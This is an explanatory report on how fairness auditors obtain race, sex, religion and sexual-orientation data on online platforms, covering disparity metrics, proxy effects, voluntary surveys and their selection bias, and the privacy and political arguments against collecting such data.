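# Collecting sensitive demographic data for fairness audits of online platforms

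## Why a fairness audit needs demographic data and why platforms lack it

A fairness audit measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. On an online platform, the system might rank job candidates, choose who sees an advertisement, or pass a guest's booking request to a host. The company that runs the system can do the audit, and so can outside regulators, journalists or academics. The auditor sorts the people affected into groups, calculates the same figure for each group, and compares the results. A disparity is the difference between two groups' figures.

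A sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, and demographic data records who belongs to which group. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019), a study of American credit, employment and health care, uses "sensitive attribute" for the classes that US civil rights law protects, such as race and sex. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from the makers of the free fairness-testing package Fairlearn, uses the term more loosely, so that even being a native speaker of a language can count. The hard cases for platforms are race, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation.

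### What an audit computes

The simplest disparity is a gap in outcomes: one group gets the good result more often than another. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, defines it for an attribute *A* as the highest group rate minus the lowest,

$$DP_A = \max_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a),$$

where Ŷ = 1 means that the system predicted or granted the positive result, and *a* runs over the groups. When the gap is zero, the system satisfies what statisticians call demographic parity.

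Measuring a gap in error rates takes more information, because the auditor must also know what the right decision would have been. Suppose a platform runs a filter that blocks fraudulent bookings. The auditor works out what share of honest guests in each group the filter wrongly blocked, and what share of fraudsters in each group it caught. The larger of the two gaps between groups is the equalized-odds gap. This measure can conflict with the previous one. If fraud is more common in one group, a filter with the same error rates for every group will still block that group more often, so the auditor has to decide which kind of equality matters.

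The remaining measure is a gap in quality of service, where a system serves everyone but works less well for some groups. For example, face recognition or a search engine may be less accurate for one group. Auditors compare accuracy across groups and often report the accuracy for the worst-served group.

A hypothetical home-rental platform receives 10,000 booking requests, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Hosts accept 94% of group A's requests (8,460) and 91% of group B's (910), so the overall acceptance rate is 93.7%. Nobody could find the three-point gap from that overall rate alone. The rate would be the same if hosts accepted every request from group A and only 37% from group B, or every request from group B and 93% from group A. An auditor needs group labels to tell these cases apart.

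The three-point gap means that group B's members are refused one and a half times as often as group A's (9% against 6%), although their acceptance rate is 97% of group A's. If the requests are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from group B, the smaller group, which is why a shortage of labels makes the estimate so much less precise. About 6% of US members of the job network LinkedIn have stated their race or ethnicity, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). If only 6% of the requests in the example had labels, the auditor would have 60 from group B, and the standard error would rise to nearly four points, more than the gap itself. That figure does not include selection bias, the error that arises when the people who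 answer differ from those who do not.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in 2021, US guests whom others would perceive as white succeeded in booking 94.1% of the time, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. The 2021 rates come from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. By 2023 the rates were 96.2% and 94.8%, so the gap had nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement is smaller when measured by failed bookings. Guests perceived as Black failed to book about 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as white in 2021, and about 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb could measure these gaps only because it had built a way to attach a perceived race to a request.

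### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

A system that never sees race or sex still needs auditing, because other inputs can carry the same information. Researchers call the idea that withholding these attributes prevents discrimination fairness through unawareness. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of inputs that carry this information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that combinations of inputs, such as a person's browsing history, can carry it too. A model trained to predict clicks or repayments will use whatever mix of inputs predicts them, and if those outcomes differ between men and women, the model can in effect reconstruct sex from the other inputs.

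Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found other users like them. To settle a housing discrimination case in 2019, the company built a second version for housing, credit and job ads that ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code. In *Algorithms that “Don't See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both versions the same list of women from public voter records and ran the same neutral ad to the two resulting audiences. The ad reached an audience that was 96.1% women with the original tool and 91.2% women with the second version. The researchers thought such a result was to be expected when so many other inputs remain, and did not attribute it to poor implementation by Facebook.

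The targeting options that remain after a platform removes sensitive ones can be obvious proxies for them. After Facebook withdrew sensitive interest categories from its advertising menu, The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) reported that advertisers could no longer choose people interested in "BET" (Black Entertainment Television) but could still choose "BET Hip Hop Awards", an audience with a 99% overlap. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that the platform's own choices about whom to show an ad can also favour one group, even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

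Even a simple scoring rule can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants scored students for the risk of improper claims using only their type of education, age, and distance from their parents' home. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, describe how this put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage. The problem went unnoticed for over ten years and affected more than 350,000 students. The organisation Algorithm Audit measured the disparity in 2023 using aggregate figures on students' origins from the national statistics office. Removing an attribute from the inputs therefore does not remove the need for an audit, and the audit becomes much harder if the operator also removes the attribute from its records.

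### Why platforms do not hold the data

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the reasons. It reports interviews with 38 people working in or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, almost all of whom called access to demographic data a significant barrier. The interviews are several years old and 80% of the participants worked in the United States, but LinkedIn's engineers still reported in 2026 that many platforms have no data on race or ethnicity, or have it for a small fraction of users.

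Legal caution is a recurring reason that platforms lack demographic data. European data protection law places special restrictions on data about ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and many companies would rather avoid such data than work out when they may use it. Bogen and colleagues found that American law requires mortgage lenders to collect data on race and sex but largely forbids other consumer lenders from doing so, and that social networks, job boards and rental sites rarely get clear guidance. Companies also worry that if they measure a disparity and fail to fix it, they will have created evidence for a lawsuit. Several people interviewed by Andrus and colleagues said that not looking was often easier.

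Companies also fear how the public would react to being asked for demographic data. One product manager imagined people replying, "You're already in trouble with data. How can I trust you with this?" That fear has some basis. Another interviewee's team wanted to improve the diversity of search results on a social media platform and asked users whether they would share more about themselves. The consensus was no, because people suspected the platform would use the answers to decide what to hide from them.

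Fairness teams also often had to justify new data by its expected effect on business targets, and when they could not, the work could stop. Platforms still infer gender from people's browsing because advertisers pay for the targeting, as Corpus and Koenecke (2026) observe in *Into the Unknown*. Race data also has commercial value. Facebook's old interest categories show that advertisers wanted to reach ethnic audiences, but the company withdrew those categories after years of criticism. The business case for race data seems to be weak mainly once legal and reputational risks are considered. Those risks can also push companies toward collection, as interviewees said that when a company's biased service was already in the news, it would start collecting a limited amount of data.

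Companies may lack demographic data even when they have long had a legal duty to avoid discrimination. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes US lenders that still lack data on most characteristics, including disability. Regulators accept estimates of customers' race, which gives lenders a reason not to ask.

Sex and age are exceptions to this shortage of data. In interviews by Andrus and colleagues, nearly every company that collected its own data had both and used them to look for bias. One reason is legal. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) lists ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and health among the EU's special categories of data, while Holstege and colleagues note that age and gender generally fall outside them. The difference also affects what outsiders can establish. Facebook's advertising tool showed Sapiezynski and colleagues the gender and age of the people their ads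 reached but not their race, so they had to devise a workaround for race. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes in job ads, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. In October the French rights watchdog ruled that the system amounted to indirect sex discrimination, and the company rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

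People have good reason to hesitate before disclosing their sexual orientation, so a voluntary survey suffers from selection bias, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes. One finance worker told Andrus and colleagues that regulators know this data is hard to get and do not enforce the ban on discriminating by sexuality. Teams end up checking for the bias they have data on, which may not be the bias that matters most.

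### Privacy and representation

The argument for collecting demographic data is that disparities are likely to go uncorrected if nobody can measure them. There are two objections, which call for different remedies.

Once a platform has recorded people's demographic data, their privacy is at risk. The main dangers, according to Osoba and colleagues, are that someone may identify individuals from results that look anonymous, or that a later manager may use a fairness dataset to discriminate. The risk grows with the amount of data and how long the company keeps it. The harm falls hardest on the people the audit is meant to help, such as religious minorities when a list of users' religions leaks.

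Representation concerns whom the audit counts and how it labels them. Google's advertising system, for example, sorts users into male, female and unknown. Corpus and Koenecke point out that the unknown users are more likely to be poor and have little presence online, or to be non-binary. An audit of only the known users would miss them. The labels are also disputed because many people do not fit the usual categories.

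Better protection against leaks doesn't improve representation, because encryption doesn't correct wrong labels. More detailed labels can also make privacy worse. Andrus and colleagues calculate that five attributes with four options each give 1,024 combinations. The 10,000 booking requests in the example would average about ten per combination, which is too few to calculate a reliable rate and makes individuals easier to identify.

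Platforms and auditors can respond to this conflict in five main ways. A platform can ask people which groups they belong to and rely on those who reply. It can refuse to collect the data if it judges that the danger to the people recorded outweighs the audit's benefit to them. Auditors can test the system without real users' records, for instance by sending it fictitious profiles. They can estimate group membership from other facts, such as a surname and an address. Or they can compute on encrypted data, so that nobody sees more than group totals. Bogen (2024) stresses in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide for practitioners, that some of these approaches can be combined. LinkedIn's system already uses survey answers, estimates and encryption together.

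## Asking people directly, and who answers

The simplest way to learn which groups people belong to is to ask them. Researchers call the answers self-reports and usually judge other methods against them. In *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023) note that the US health department considers self-reported race and ethnicity the "gold standard" of accuracy.

Asking also has a moral advantage, because people can name their own identity or refuse to answer, which makes consent at least possible. An estimate from a surname can put someone in the wrong group, and that person will probably never find out. One interviewee at a social media company told Andrus and colleagues that the company would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent.

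The other argument for asking is that unrecorded harm is easy to deny. In one case from the same interviews, a health care model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team had reason to investigate only because patients' languages were recorded, and it found that part of the problem was a lack of material about the infection in Spanish.

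Self-report suits some audits better than others. A host who turns down a guest may be reacting to a name or photograph, in which case the race the host perceives matters more than the race the guest reports. But if an audit is testing whether a job site's rankings work less well for Black members, self-reported race is the natural place to start.

### What companies expect when they consider asking

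Few of the companies in Andrus and colleagues' interviews had acted on this case. Of the 38 participants, 34 worked at for-profit technology companies, and just over half were at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers found them through their own contacts, mailing lists and LinkedIn searches. They chose people who worked on detecting bias or knew the relevant rules, so most participants had reason to want the data.

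The participants' most common complaint about self-reports was that the answers were unreliable or incomplete. One participant, who worked in American finance, said the law allowed optional surveys but response rates were very low, so the company used the answers only to check data from other sources. Explaining the purpose more clearly might have brought in more answers, but better data could also have increased the company's legal liability, so it had little reason to try.

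A platform with millions of existing users also has to work out when to ask them. One consultant wondered whether any company would show all its users a pop-up about gender identity, given the risk to its reputation. Blank answers are also hard to interpret. At one social media company, "unknown" gender covered both users who had never answered and users who had said they did not want to.

These difficulties added to the legal and commercial worries that keep platforms from collecting demographic data. Privacy teams wanted proof that new data was necessary, which is hard to give before anyone has looked for a disparity. Some practitioners did not know what they would be allowed to do if they found one. One researcher said that after they told a policy team a product failed for a particular group, the team asked why anyone had tested for that group when no policy mentioned it.

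Andrus and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that companies need an easier way to collect the data. A few practitioners were not confident that their employers would keep the data from being used for other purposes. The researchers also cite critics who warned during the Covid-19 pandemic that racial health data, without a commitment to act on it, could feed stories that blamed the worst-affected groups. Andrus and colleagues recommend that a company decide what it wants to achieve, and give its teams the power to achieve it, before it starts collecting. They would also give the people the data describes a say in what the company collects and how it uses it.

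Health care workers in the study already thought of collection as "data donation", similar to giving blood. But blood donors can be fairly sure their blood will help a patient, while people who give data have less assurance about how it will be used. One consultant suggested that outside auditors could require companies to make enforceable public promises to use the data only for fairness work. Another participant thought companies should at least report a summary of the results to the people who had answered. The researchers interviewed people who might collect the data, not people who would have to provide it, so they could not determine whether either step would persuade users.

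### Fifty years of data minimisation in the US government

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs. Gupta and colleagues describe the US government as a large-scale experiment in data minimisation that began with the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts what federal agencies may collect and share. Under a 1980 law on paperwork, an agency that wants to add a question to a form also typically needs approval from the White House budget office and has to invite public comment.

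In January 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equitably, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. Gupta and colleagues read all 25 available plans that agencies filed in response and closely studied ten large agencies that handle claims such as benefits, taxes and patents.

Of the 25 plans, 21 listed a lack of demographic data as an obstacle. Eight agencies committed to changing their forms and two planned surveys, but 13 gave at best a partial or generic description of what they would do. None of the ten agencies systematically collected demographic data that it could link to its programmes' performance. The two with a systematic approach, the Social Security Administration and the health department, linked their records to data from elsewhere rather than asking people directly.

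The law directly blocked collection for some or all programmes at four of the ten agencies. Others were often held back by old, fragmented computer systems or a shortage of money and staff. Some agencies, and some of the employers and lenders that would have had to gather the data, resisted because of what it might reveal. Agencies also feared that asking would discourage people from taking part. Tax experts thought that asking about race on the main income tax form could lead some people not to file at all, even if auditors never saw the answers.

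When people do not report their race, an organisation that needs an answer may guess. In 2018 and 2019 the Department of Agriculture ran a $25 billion programme for farmers hurt by foreign tariffs, and fewer than a third of the recipients reported their race. The department's software required an entry, so local staff filled in the rest based on the farmers' appearance, although the department had banned this in 2011. The finished dataset listed a race for every farmer, so users could easily have missed that most had never answered.

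Asking at the wrong stage can be just as damaging. The housing department required demographic data only for people who received its disaster grants, not for everyone who applied, so it was impossible to tell whether some groups were more likely to be turned down. A platform that surveyed only successful job applicants would have the same problem.

Gupta and colleagues reviewed 531 responses to a government consultation on the order and found nearly universal calls for more data, with little opposition on privacy grounds. But the people and groups who write to a consultation are not a sample of those who fill in the forms, so the farmers' behaviour is better evidence of how people respond when asked. The researchers recommend keeping the Privacy Act but making it easier to link records for bias assessments. Their findings suggest that legal permission alone would not have been enough, since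 some agencies had it and still got poor data.

### How a voluntary survey works

In a survey for a fairness audit, the auditor must be able to connect each person's answers to what happened to them. A company that collects applicants' ethnicities anonymously can report the ethnic makeup of its applicants, but not of those it rejected. Respondents' privacy therefore has to be protected by limiting who can link answers to outcomes, and for what purpose.

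A typical example is the software company Atlassian's *diversity survey privacy notice*, which tells job applicants that the survey is voluntary and requires them to opt in. Applicants can skip any question, including those on race, disability and sexual orientation. The company promises to use the answers only as the notice describes, and says that declining will not harm an application.

How a platform handles the answers matters as much as the form itself. Bogen lists safeguards such as replacing names with codes, restricting which staff and systems can reach the data, deleting it when it is no longer needed, and letting people correct or withdraw their answers. She also suggests giving the work to a separate team. Gupta and colleagues make a similar proposal for government, in which the Treasury's tax analysts could access demographic records but the tax service's audit units could not.

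At the financial companies in the study by Andrus and colleagues, compliance teams with special access tested finished models and sent back any they found discriminatory. This separation made it harder for engineers to game the test, but it could also leave them unaware of how their models affected people.

Limits on how a platform uses the answers are the hardest for an outsider to check. When LinkedIn began asking US members about race, gender, disability and veteran status, Social Media Today reported that the company would not use the answers to identify people to other members, recruiters or employers. The stated aim was to measure whether opportunities on the site were equitable. In July 2023 the campaign group Legal Insurrection (2023) complained to LinkedIn about a recruiting feature, quoting the company as saying that it also used demographic data "to help recruiters find a more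 diverse group of qualified candidates."

These statements may be compatible, since a platform can change which candidates a recruiter sees without revealing anyone's race. Some members may welcome that use of their data, but helping recruiters is a different purpose from measuring disparities, and a member who agreed to one might not have agreed to the other.

### Why a small sample can mislead

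Osoba and colleagues consider answers from about 6% of LinkedIn's US members too few for general fairness measurement. The answers also come only from members who chose to give them, which creates selection bias.

A larger version of the hypothetical home-rental platform has 100,000 guests, who each make one booking request. Hosts accept 94% of the 90,000 requests from group A and 91% of the 10,000 from group B, so the true gap in acceptance rates is three percentage points. The platform then asks all the guests which group they belong to. In group A, 6% of both accepted and rejected guests answer. In group B, 6% of accepted guests answer but only 3% of rejected guests do, perhaps because more of them have left the site in annoyance.

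The platform now has answers from 546 successful and 27 unsuccessful guests in group B, which gives an acceptance rate of 95.3%, so group B appears to do better than group A. If unsuccessful guests are instead eager to respond and 12% of them answer, the sample includes 108 of them, the rate is 83.5%, and the gap appears to be 10.5 points. About 6% of all guests answer in either case, so the platform can't detect the distortion from the overall response rate.

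In general, if a group's true acceptance rate is *p*, and successful and unsuccessful guests answer at rates *r*₁ and *r*₀, the rate among those who answer is on average

$$\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}.$$

This equals *p* only when the two response rates are the same, except in the extreme cases where hosts accept everyone or no one. Doubling both response rates doesn't change the result, so a larger sample with the same pattern of answers would be just as wrong, and the auditor would probably trust it more. A group can answer less often than others without biasing its own estimated acceptance rate, because the bias comes from a connection between the decision to answer and the outcome the auditor is measuring. Gupta and colleagues note that minority groups often have lower response rates to surveys, which makes results for them less precise.

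LinkedIn tried to correct for this with propensity scores. In the standard version, an analyst uses facts known about everyone, such as how often they use the site, to predict how likely each person was to answer. The analyst then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, so that respondents from types of members who rarely answer also represent the many who did not. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected results showed the right direction of bias, but that estimating its size accurately was difficult.

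A likely reason is that the method can adjust only for information in the platform's records, which don't show distrust of the company or a bad experience elsewhere. Either may affect both whether people answer and how they fare on the site. The platform also doesn't know the race of people who didn't answer, so it can't check directly whether the predictions are accurate within each racial group.

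Suppose that 12% of group B's unsuccessful guests answer but the model estimates 9%. Each of the 108 who answer then counts for about eleven guests instead of about eight. Group B's corrected acceptance rate is 88.3%, and the gap is 5.7 points, which correctly shows group B as worse off but is nearly double the true gap. If instead only 3% answer and the model estimates 5%, the correction gets the direction wrong, and group B still appears to do slightly better than group A.

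LinkedIn's teams need to know the size to decide on a fix. The method would also have needed recalibrating for each AI system under test. LinkedIn rejected it in favour of the encrypted system it uses now.

People who do answer may answer too late to be counted. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, studied the records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 US primary care practices. Because the database kept a dated copy of every change, they could compare what an audit would have shown at the time with what it showed after missing race data had been added. Delays were common and varied by race. For individual practices, it was not unusual for the measured rate of a health outcome to be wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

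Estimating the missing demographic data from names and addresses did not significantly reduce the errors across all the outcomes, even though the estimates were fairly accurate for individuals. Gosciak and colleagues could not tell whether data were missing because patients were reluctant to answer or because clinics forgot to ask or sent in their data late. Platforms could easily have the same trouble with new users, who may not reach the demographic questions until after their first weeks on a site.

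### What might persuade people to answer

If low response is the problem, it helps to know what would raise it. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) recruited 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed the answers of 795. They asked participants about sharing personal data to check automated hiring systems for bias. The data-sharing arrangements included secure computation, in which organisations calculate a joint result without seeing each other's data. Participants first read an illustrated introduction and had to pass a short test on it.

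Each participant then made five choices. Every time they saw two possible schemes and could pick one or reject both. The schemes differed in seven features, such as the payment, who stored the data and what the audit was for. From the choices the researchers estimated how much each person valued every option, and calculated the weight of a feature *k* as

$$I_k = \frac{\max_l u_{kl} - \min_l u_{kl}}{\sum_j \left(\max_l u_{jl} - \min_l u_{jl}\right)},$$

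where *u* is the value of option *l* of that feature. A feature gets a large weight if switching from its worst option to its best makes a big difference to people's choices. Afterwards, participants ranked the seven features directly.

| Feature | Weight in choices | Weight in direct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Fairness aim | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Method of protecting privacy | 15.1% | 19.1% |
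| Type of information collected | 10.8% | 17.6% |

People said that privacy mattered most to them and money least, yet payment had the most influence on what they chose. Data storage had the second most influence, at 20.3%, so they still cared about risk. When they rated storage options separately, they scored research centres much higher than commercial companies. They also preferred outside auditors and regulators to the companies that develop the hiring systems, which is a problem for a platform that wants to run its own survey.

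The 19.2% weight on the fairness aim shows that people cared what the audit was for, but not that they would give up their data for equality between groups. Every scheme aimed either to treat demographic groups similarly, to treat similar individuals similarly, or to select the most qualified candidates, and the last aim got the highest ratings. The weight on payment likewise depends on the amounts offered, which ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card.

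Surprisingly, people were more willing to share their data when asked for more of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 66.7 for sharing demographic data alone and 75.3 for sharing it together with hiring decisions and qualifications. Participants also preferred schemes that would use the data to develop hiring systems as well as to evaluate them. He and colleagues suggest that people could see more clearly how a fuller set of data would help. The study did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, a platform that asks only for ethnicity, with no visible connection to a result, may be making the least persuasive request.

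All these figures are more useful for comparing ways of asking than for predicting a response rate. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received €2 for about ten minutes, so they were already willing to answer a stranger's questions for money. They rated only hypothetical schemes, and such ratings are weak evidence of how many people would hand over data to a real hiring audit.

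The people whose answers an audit needs most may have the strongest reasons to withhold them. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (Quyoum, Wong and colleagues, 2025) analyses interviews with 44 people in England and Scotland about online health, social housing and energy services. Many feared that their data could lead to discrimination or penalties, often because of racism they had already experienced. Some also worried that refusing to give their ethnicity would make them look as if they were hiding something.

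Some of them dealt with this by choosing "prefer not to say". Others gave a deliberately vague answer, such as "Black other" instead of "Black Caribbean", or stressed that they were British. With such answers, an audit that compares broad groups might still be accurate, but one that looks for disparities affecting Caribbean users would miss some of those users. Unlike a refusal to answer, a vague answer wouldn't show the auditors that anything was missing.

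Several interviewees were nevertheless willing to share their ethnicity if it would help others. One, whom police had stopped more than 40 times, hesitated to sign even the study's consent form, but did so "for the greater good". Another dismissed ethnicity questions as a tick-box exercise that would not stop anyone from being racist. Quyoum and colleagues recommend that services collect as little as possible, explain the purpose clearly, promise that people can refuse without consequences, and let them choose how much detail to give.

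The two studies seem to disagree on one point. In the survey by He and colleagues, non-white participants were more willing than white ones to accept basic privacy protection and to let commercial companies store the data. The difference may be due to who took part. Quyoum and colleagues selected 44 of 101 interviews because the participants had talked at length about privacy or security, whereas He and colleagues did not select job seekers for their privacy concerns. Across all 101 interviews, scams and fraud were a bigger worry than racial profiling. A platform could learn more by randomly varying the payment and explanation in a real request to its own users, although it would still not know the ethnicity of those who ignored the request.

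## The case against collecting the data

Some critics think platforms should not collect demographic data even if every user would answer. One group wants disparities reduced but fears what companies and governments will do with the records. Another holds that institutions should not sort people by race or religion at all. Better security might reassure the first group but would not address the second group's objection.

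### The fear of what happens to the records

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue that collecting demographic data can bring new harms to people who are already badly treated, and that most discussion covers only the loss of individual privacy. They accept that most ways of finding discrimination need such data, and do not argue against all use of it. They wrote the paper at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by philanthropies and companies.

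The most familiar of these harms is exposure. Anyone who obtains an audit's records can use them to discriminate. Governments increasingly request company data, and an immigration agency could infer a person's legal status from their country of birth and language. Aspen Digital gives the example of a multinational company that wants to serve LGBTQIA+ users better but operates in countries where that identity is a crime. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* points out that removing names protects minorities the least, because fewer people in the dataset share their attributes.

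The 1940 US census recorded race under a promise of confidentiality. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau produced tables showing where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. The army used them to plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer documented the Bureau's role. In 2007 they also showed that in 1943 it had given the Treasury the names of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress had suspended the confidentiality rule in 1942, so the disclosure was apparently legal.

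A promise about data can therefore last only as long as the law that backs it. In addition, most of the damage in this case came from group totals, which privacy methods usually treat as safe to release. A fairness audit's totals would be less dangerous because a table of booking acceptance rates does not show where anyone lives.

On 2 October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company that now belongs to Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) over data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr took part in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement an app user sees. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), Xandr processed at least users' advertising IDs, their IP addresses and the fact that they used Grindr. The authority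 counted this as data on sexual orientation, which required explicit consent. Xandr had relied on the consent Grindr collected, but that consent was invalid.

In an earlier case against Grindr, the company argued that some of its users were straight or bi-curious, so using the app revealed nothing certain about anyone. The authority rejected that argument and noted that Grindr had also shared precise locations, which increased the danger (Fortune, 2021). Xandr deleted Grindr records during the later investigation, so outsiders may never learn everything it held (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Xandr had three weeks to appeal (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*).

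Andrus and Villeneuve also fear wider surveillance of groups that institutions already watch closely. Agencies have often justified intrusive data collection in poor or minority communities as a way to improve services. Data about some members of a group can also expose others who shared nothing, which researchers call a privacy dependency. For example, the US immigration enforcement agency bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Privacy dependencies are a serious problem for any survey that relies on individual consent, because the people who agree to answer cannot consent for the rest.

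People who feel watched also share less. When Grindr users learned that the app had passed HIV statuses to analytics firms, far fewer of them listed their status. In 2026, Grindr agreed to pay £26 million to settle a British claim over the alleged sharing of such data. The settlement covers 12,000 people and includes no admission of liability (Rijo, 2026, *Grindr pays £26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing*).

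An organisation may also reuse the data for purposes that people did not agree to. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool the US government developed in 2019 using prisoners' demographic and criminal records. Its purpose was to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide them to suitable programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide whom to move to home confinement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Similarly, a company might survey job applicants to audit its screening software for fairness, and later use their answers to target job advertisements.

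### Who decides what counts as unfair

A company that collects demographic data usually also chooses the fairness test, so it can define unfairness in a way that lets its system pass. Andrus and Villeneuve worry that firms will adjust their systems to meet such a test and then advertise them as fair, while little changes for the people who supplied the data. This harm would remain even if the data never leaked and the company never reused it.

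One popular test, the 80 percent rule, flags any group whose success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The hypothetical home-rental platform, with its three-point gap, passes easily. It would still pass if hosts accepted 94% of group A's requests and only 76% of group B's, which would mean refusing group B four times as often. A company with sole control of the data could call that result fair without consulting the guests in group B, who would be unlikely to agree.

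Whole industries can set the standard of fairness this way. Insurers established "actuarial fairness", the idea that each customer should pay for their own risk, and used it to defend charging some demographic groups more.

A fairness audit can also distract from the question of whether a system should exist. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* discusses scores that help US courts decide whether to jail people before trial. Most of the debate has been about whether the scores are racially biased, but the paper suggests that the greater harm may be detaining people because of statistical patterns at all. In such cases, it argues, gathering demographic data would probably do more harm than good, because it makes the problem look fixable. This is the clearest argument in the Partnership's work against collecting the data, but it applies only to systems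 that should not exist, and few people would say that of a job board or a rental site.

The cases of misuse above involved a census, an advertising auction, commercial location data and a prison tool, and none began as a fairness audit. This is only weak reassurance, because so few companies have collected data on race or sexual orientation for audits that there has been little opportunity for misuse. The 1940 census also had an ordinary purpose, but that did not protect the people it counted from misuse of their data.

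### What stays hidden without the data

The main reply to these fears is that disparities continue whether or not anyone records them. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Non-Use* gives the example of Covid-19 in the United States. The national public health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. The particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people was largely hidden until the data and the methods for estimating race improved.

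Without demographic data, companies tend to learn about discrimination from public complaints. Google Photos tagged pictures of Black users as gorillas, and the Apple Card reportedly gave women lower credit limits. Users discovered and publicised both problems. Complaints can reveal errors that a single person can recognise, but no guest on the rental platform could notice a three-point gap in acceptance rates, because each guest sees only their own bookings.

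Companies can also infer much of the information that critics don't want them to collect. Facebook used to sort people by "ethnic affinity" for advertisers, and Xandr handled data on sexual orientation without asking anyone about it. Andrus and Villeneuve add that a system can match patterns of behaviour and end up treating someone as an "Asian man" without storing that label. If a platform already makes such inferences to sell advertising, it is hard to see how declining to run an audit protects its users.

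A survey can add to the danger people already face from platforms' guesses about them. If an advertising system guesses that someone is gay, they can deny it, but a stored answer in which they said so is much harder to explain away. This added danger is greater for sexual orientation in a country that prosecutes gay people than for race in a country where the law protects minorities.

### The objection to sorting people at all

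The French republican argument starts from the citizen's relationship to the state. Article 1 of the constitution guarantees equality before the law "without distinction of origin, race or religion". The idea goes back to the Revolution, when the deputy Stanislas de Clermont-Tonnerre argued in 1789 that Jews should become citizens, and said that France should refuse them everything as a nation and grant them everything as individuals. On this view, a state that counts its citizens by ethnicity begins to treat them as members of rival communities, and they come to make political claims on that basis.

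In 2007 France's Constitutional Council applied the principle to statistics. It struck down a measure that Parliament had passed to make research on discrimination and integration easier, and held that such studies could use objective data but could not rest on ethnic origin or race. The anti-racist organisation SOS Racisme had campaigned against the measure. French opponents often share the fear of records too, because of memories of the wartime files on Jews in France.

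French republicans do not necessarily object to measuring discrimination. Official surveys ask where people's parents were born, which reveals disparities affecting the children of immigrants. But a survey that goes back only one generation cannot distinguish someone whose grandparents came from Mali from someone whose family has always lived in Normandy, although an employer may treat them differently.

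The American argument concerns equal treatment by public institutions. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that "Our Constitution is color-blind" in his 1896 dissent from the Supreme Court's approval of segregated railway carriages. Chief Justice John Roberts drew on the same tradition in the 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Both judges were writing about how institutions treat people, so someone could agree with them and still want racial data to check whether institutions obey the rule.

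Proposition 54, a 2003 California ballot measure, would have stopped the state from classifying people by race in public education, contracting and employment. Its definition of classifying included collecting racial data on government forms, with exceptions, including one for medical research. Its sponsor, Ward Connerly, had earlier led the successful campaign to end racial preferences in the state's public institutions. Supporters argued that official racial categories perpetuate the divisions they describe. About 64% of voters rejected the measure.

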